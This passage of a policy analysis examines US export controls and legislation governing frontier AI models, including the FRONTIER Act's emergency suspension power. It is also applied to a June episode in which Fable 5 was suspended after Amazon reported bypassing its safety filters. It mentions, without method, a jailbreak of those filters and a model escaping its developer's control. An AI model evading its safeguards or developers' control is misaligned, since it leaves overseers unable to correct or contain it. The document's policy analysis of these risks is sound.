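BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and accepted comments until the same day. It explained the delay in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) by citing ECRA's requirement that the agency's rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely". Nobody ever had to comply, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that the announcement followed protests from industry and American partners. Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

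That announcement didn't remove any of the rule's text, although it is often described as a repeal. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from May, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce hadn't completed the steps needed to rescind it. GAO also decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce disagreed, arguing that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion.

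In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review that would, among other things, have rescinded parts of the Diffusion Rule. It withdrew the draft in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 19 November it removed 4E091 and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule, although Morrison Foerster notes that it kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and a provision on foreign-made chips.

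For 18 months, companies had to work out which parts of the Diffusion Rule they could ignore, because officials had stopped applying it but left it on the books. In 2023, BIS had begun requiring a licence for advanced chips going to companies with headquarters in countries such as China, wherever the chips were delivered. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement to another section, and exporters asked whether it had lapsed with the rest of the rule. BIS (2026) said in guidance dated 31 May that it still applied. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, had to trace the requirement from section to section to explain the answer to its clients.

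### A temporary category for new technology

BIS can list a technology faster through 0Y521, a set of temporary entries for items that don't fit anywhere else on the control list. The Y stands for a letter for the kind of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. Commerce can add an item if Defense and State agree that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that there are foreign-policy reasons to control it. The entry lasts for a year, and BIS can normally extend it for two more.

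In January 2020, BIS used this category to control software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. The rule listed four features and covered only software that had all of them. It took effect the day BIS published it, and BIS accepted comments afterwards.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do the same for frontier models once it has identified the "technical parameters" that concern it. This would have been a clear improvement on the June letter, because OpenAI and Google would have faced the same test as Anthropic, the entry would have had an expiry date, and two other departments would have had to agree to it.

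The category is less useful for deciding who may use a model. BIS requires a licence to send these items to any country except Canada, so exports to a Danish hospital would need one, and the usual exceptions for allies mostly don't apply. Listing a model also wouldn't settle whether using it remotely counts as an export.

### Validated end users

BIS's best published test for a trusted partner is its validated end-user programme, which it set up in 2007 for companies in China and later opened to India. A foreign company that BIS approves can receive listed American items without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres that want advanced AI chips. These data centres can be in any country where the chips need a licence, except countries under an American arms embargo (Crosby and López-Casero, *New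 Data Center Validated End User Authorization*, 2024).

Applicants describe their business, their ownership and how they would use and protect the items. Data centres also describe their customers and their physical and computer security. Applicants do this work once, at the start, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* presents as a saving compared with many individual licences. In return, applicants accept visits from American officials.

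A committee from several departments considers whether the company does only civilian work, has followed export rules before and can keep the items secure. Under the programme's long-standing procedure, the committee has 30 days to decide once its members have the complete application. It must vote unanimously to admit a company but can remove one by majority vote. BIS publishes each approved company's name, the items it may receive and the sites it may use.

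A company can still lose its status. BIS removed three companies in December 2024, in the same rule that put 140 others on a trade blacklist (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). In August 2025, BIS announced that it would remove the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix in 120 days. The two companies later received annual licences instead. The announcement was a serious setback for Samsung, which had invested heavily in China on the assumption that it could keep importing American equipment. But the notice period gave Samsung time to prepare, whereas Lutnick could have removed a company from his June list overnight.

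Under a programme like this, the Danish grid operator could answer most of the questions that it couldn't answer under the current framework. It would know where to apply, what the committee would consider and roughly when to expect a decision. But few companies joined the original programme, and a small utility might find the paperwork too expensive.

### The November 2026 chip rule

BIS's November rule concerns data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It is much more precise than the June letter.

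"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates from a chip's speed and the size of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. BIS adds together data centres that work as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two buildings. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for a permitted customer and later rents them to a Chinese customer.

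A Malaysian data-centre company can work out from these rules what it may sell, but it couldn't comment on them beforehand. Data centres that already serve affected customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January, which leaves BIS 29 days to make any changes before the licence deadline.

By contrast, the AI Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to comment before they had to comply. Both rules were public, so publication doesn't guarantee consultation. Publication lets people follow a rule, while consultation lets them point out mistakes before it hurts anyone. A government in a hurry can reasonably postpone consultation, but urgency doesn't justify keeping a rule secret once it applies.

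It is less clear how the rule treats past conduct. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, states that American export controls did not bar data centres from providing this kind of remote access before November. If BIS now penalised companies for relying on its own advisory opinions, the rule's publication in November would have come too late for them.

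BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Companies send their objections to BIS, although people elsewhere made the choices in the rule.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains the most detailed proposal for an emergency power over models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

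The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and had more than $50 million in revenue over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A developer above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire an independent organisation, licensed by Commerce, to assess its safety continuously. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

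Commerce could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the act until Congress amends it.

Under section 8, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as giving help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available. An order could cover everyone or only particular users and uses.

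The procedure has two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. He could skip the notice if the danger was too urgent, but would have to explain why in writing. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary would then have to decide within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence for the order.

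He could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and he would have to lift it once the developer met them. A developer could challenge a final order in court, where the judge could strike it down as arbitrary or capricious. ECRA rules out that kind of review for BIS's letters.

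This procedure would have given Anthropic much of what it lacked in June, but its protections for the first 45 days are weaker than they look. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The Secretary would have to send a copy to Congress within three days but wouldn't have to publish it. If Lutnick had used this procedure on 12 June, he could have kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days without any judge considering whether Amazon's evidence was good enough. He would not have had to publish his reasons until he lifted the order.

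The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another letter like the one in June, which Lutnick based on diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could cite the same reason and argue that the limit didn't apply. Congress could close this gap by extending the limit to any order that takes a model away from its users, whatever reason officials give.

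*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, makes a different criticism, that officials would learn about many problems they couldn't act on. Developers would have to report some incidents that harmed nobody, such as a model escaping its developer's control, but the government could restrict a model only for very large dangers. That drawback seems acceptable given how strong the power is, since officials could still negotiate with the developer or use ordinary fines if it had broken the act.

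LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven other AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### China's catalogue

China publishes a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. In August 2020, its ministries of commerce and science added several kinds of AI to the restricted list, including voice-controlled interfaces and systems that recommend content by analysing users' data. The July 2025 version added technology for making battery cathodes.

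A Chinese company that wants to export a restricted technology applies to its provincial commerce department before starting serious negotiations with the buyer. Officials have 30 working days to decide. If they approve, the company can negotiate and sign a contract, then apply for the licence itself, which takes up to 15 more working days.

The entries describe technologies in a line or two and don't set thresholds, so a company may not know whether they cover its own recommendation system. The entries also don't seem to have stopped Chinese laboratories from publishing the weights of their best models.

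The 2020 change suggests that a government can publish a general rule and still aim it at one company. President Trump was trying to force ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. During the negotiations, China added recommendation systems to the catalogue with immediate effect, so ByteDance would need Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm that made TikTok valuable. The entry applied to every company in China, but few people doubted that it was meant for ByteDance. Beijing did consult the public before its 2023 and 2025 revisions.

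### A rule for access to models

The following table combines the most useful parts of these designs into one rule.

| Part | What the rule would require | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Covers remote use of a model as well as copies of its weights | 4E091 for weights; remote use needs a new statute |
| Threshold | With safeguards off, the model takes over a standard test network in at least half of 50 attempts, and no open-weight model can | A replacement for 10^26, plus the Diffusion Rule's exemption |
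| Review before release | The developer submits its results and may release the model after 30 days unless Commerce objects in writing | Encryption exception |
| Destinations | No access for residents of arms-embargoed countries or Macau, or for companies with headquarters or a parent there | November chip rule, extended to individuals |
| Partners | Approved organisations on a public list may use a version with fewer safeguards | Validated end users |
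| Emergency order | Lasts up to 45 days, with written conditions for ending it | FRONTIER Act |
| Reasons and appeal | A public summary within three days, a decision after a hearing within 10 days, and court review from the start | FRONTIER Act, with stronger protections |

Congress would have to pass most of this. Export law doesn't clearly cover remote use, and the Remote Access Security Act would fix only that problem. A power to withdraw a model from Americans would need a provision like section 8.

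The threshold is the hardest part to get right. Judging by AISI's results, a rule based on The Last Ones would probably have covered Mythos 5 but not GPT-5.5, while one based on the better-defended Zero Energy would have covered neither. People can reasonably disagree about which test is better, but a published rule would at least let them argue about it before a launch.

The result also depends on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding in at least half of 10 attempts, but only about a 10% chance of doing so in 50. Testers should also use a new network of similar difficulty each time.

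### The June facts under this rule

Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to submit its test results for both models by about 10 May to launch on 9 June. Officials who doubted Fable 5's safeguards would have had to object in writing during those 30 days. If they had not, the launch would have counted as permitted, and there would be no dispute now about whether they gave permission. The foreign telecoms company that officials objected to would have had to apply for access to Mythos, and officials could have refused the application without threatening Anthropic with export controls.

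After Amazon's report on 11 June, the question would have been whether an ordinary user of Fable 5 could now do what the threshold describes. That is narrower than whether the jailbreak was "serious", and Amazon's test of known and planted flaws didn't answer it. On the public evidence, Commerce would have had a weak case, though the NSA may have given officials information that strengthened it.

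If Lutnick had issued an emergency order anyway on 12 June, he would have had to suspend Fable 5 openly for Americans as well as foreigners, since an American criminal could use the same bypass. He would also have had to write down what would end the order, such as a classifier that blocked the bypass 99% of the time, and Anthropic could have started work on that target the same evening.

The government would have had no reason to include Mythos 5 in the order, because Amazon had got past Fable 5's filters and the partners using Mythos 5 already had a version with fewer filters. American security teams and any British or Danish organisation on the approved list could have kept looking for flaws. Anthropic's foreign engineers could have helped to fix the filters.

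If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on Monday 15 June, Commerce would have had to decide by 25 June. In those 10 days, testers could have used the bypass to run Fable 5 on the test network. If Fable 5 had fallen short of the threshold, it would have returned after about 13 days instead of 18. If it had reached the threshold, the suspension would have continued until the new classifier was ready, which was around 30 June.

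The rule might not have restored access to Fable 5 much sooner. It would have mattered more to the people who lost access for no clear reason, and to other developers, who could have read the decision and checked their own safeguards against it.

It would also have changed what happened after tests showed in November that the free model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5. Commerce would have had to check whether Kimi K3.1 Pro met the threshold too. If it did, Commerce could no longer have restricted Mythos 5, and officials who still wanted a control would have had to propose a higher threshold, perhaps one based on Zero Energy. Both of OpenAI's Astra models would have met that threshold.
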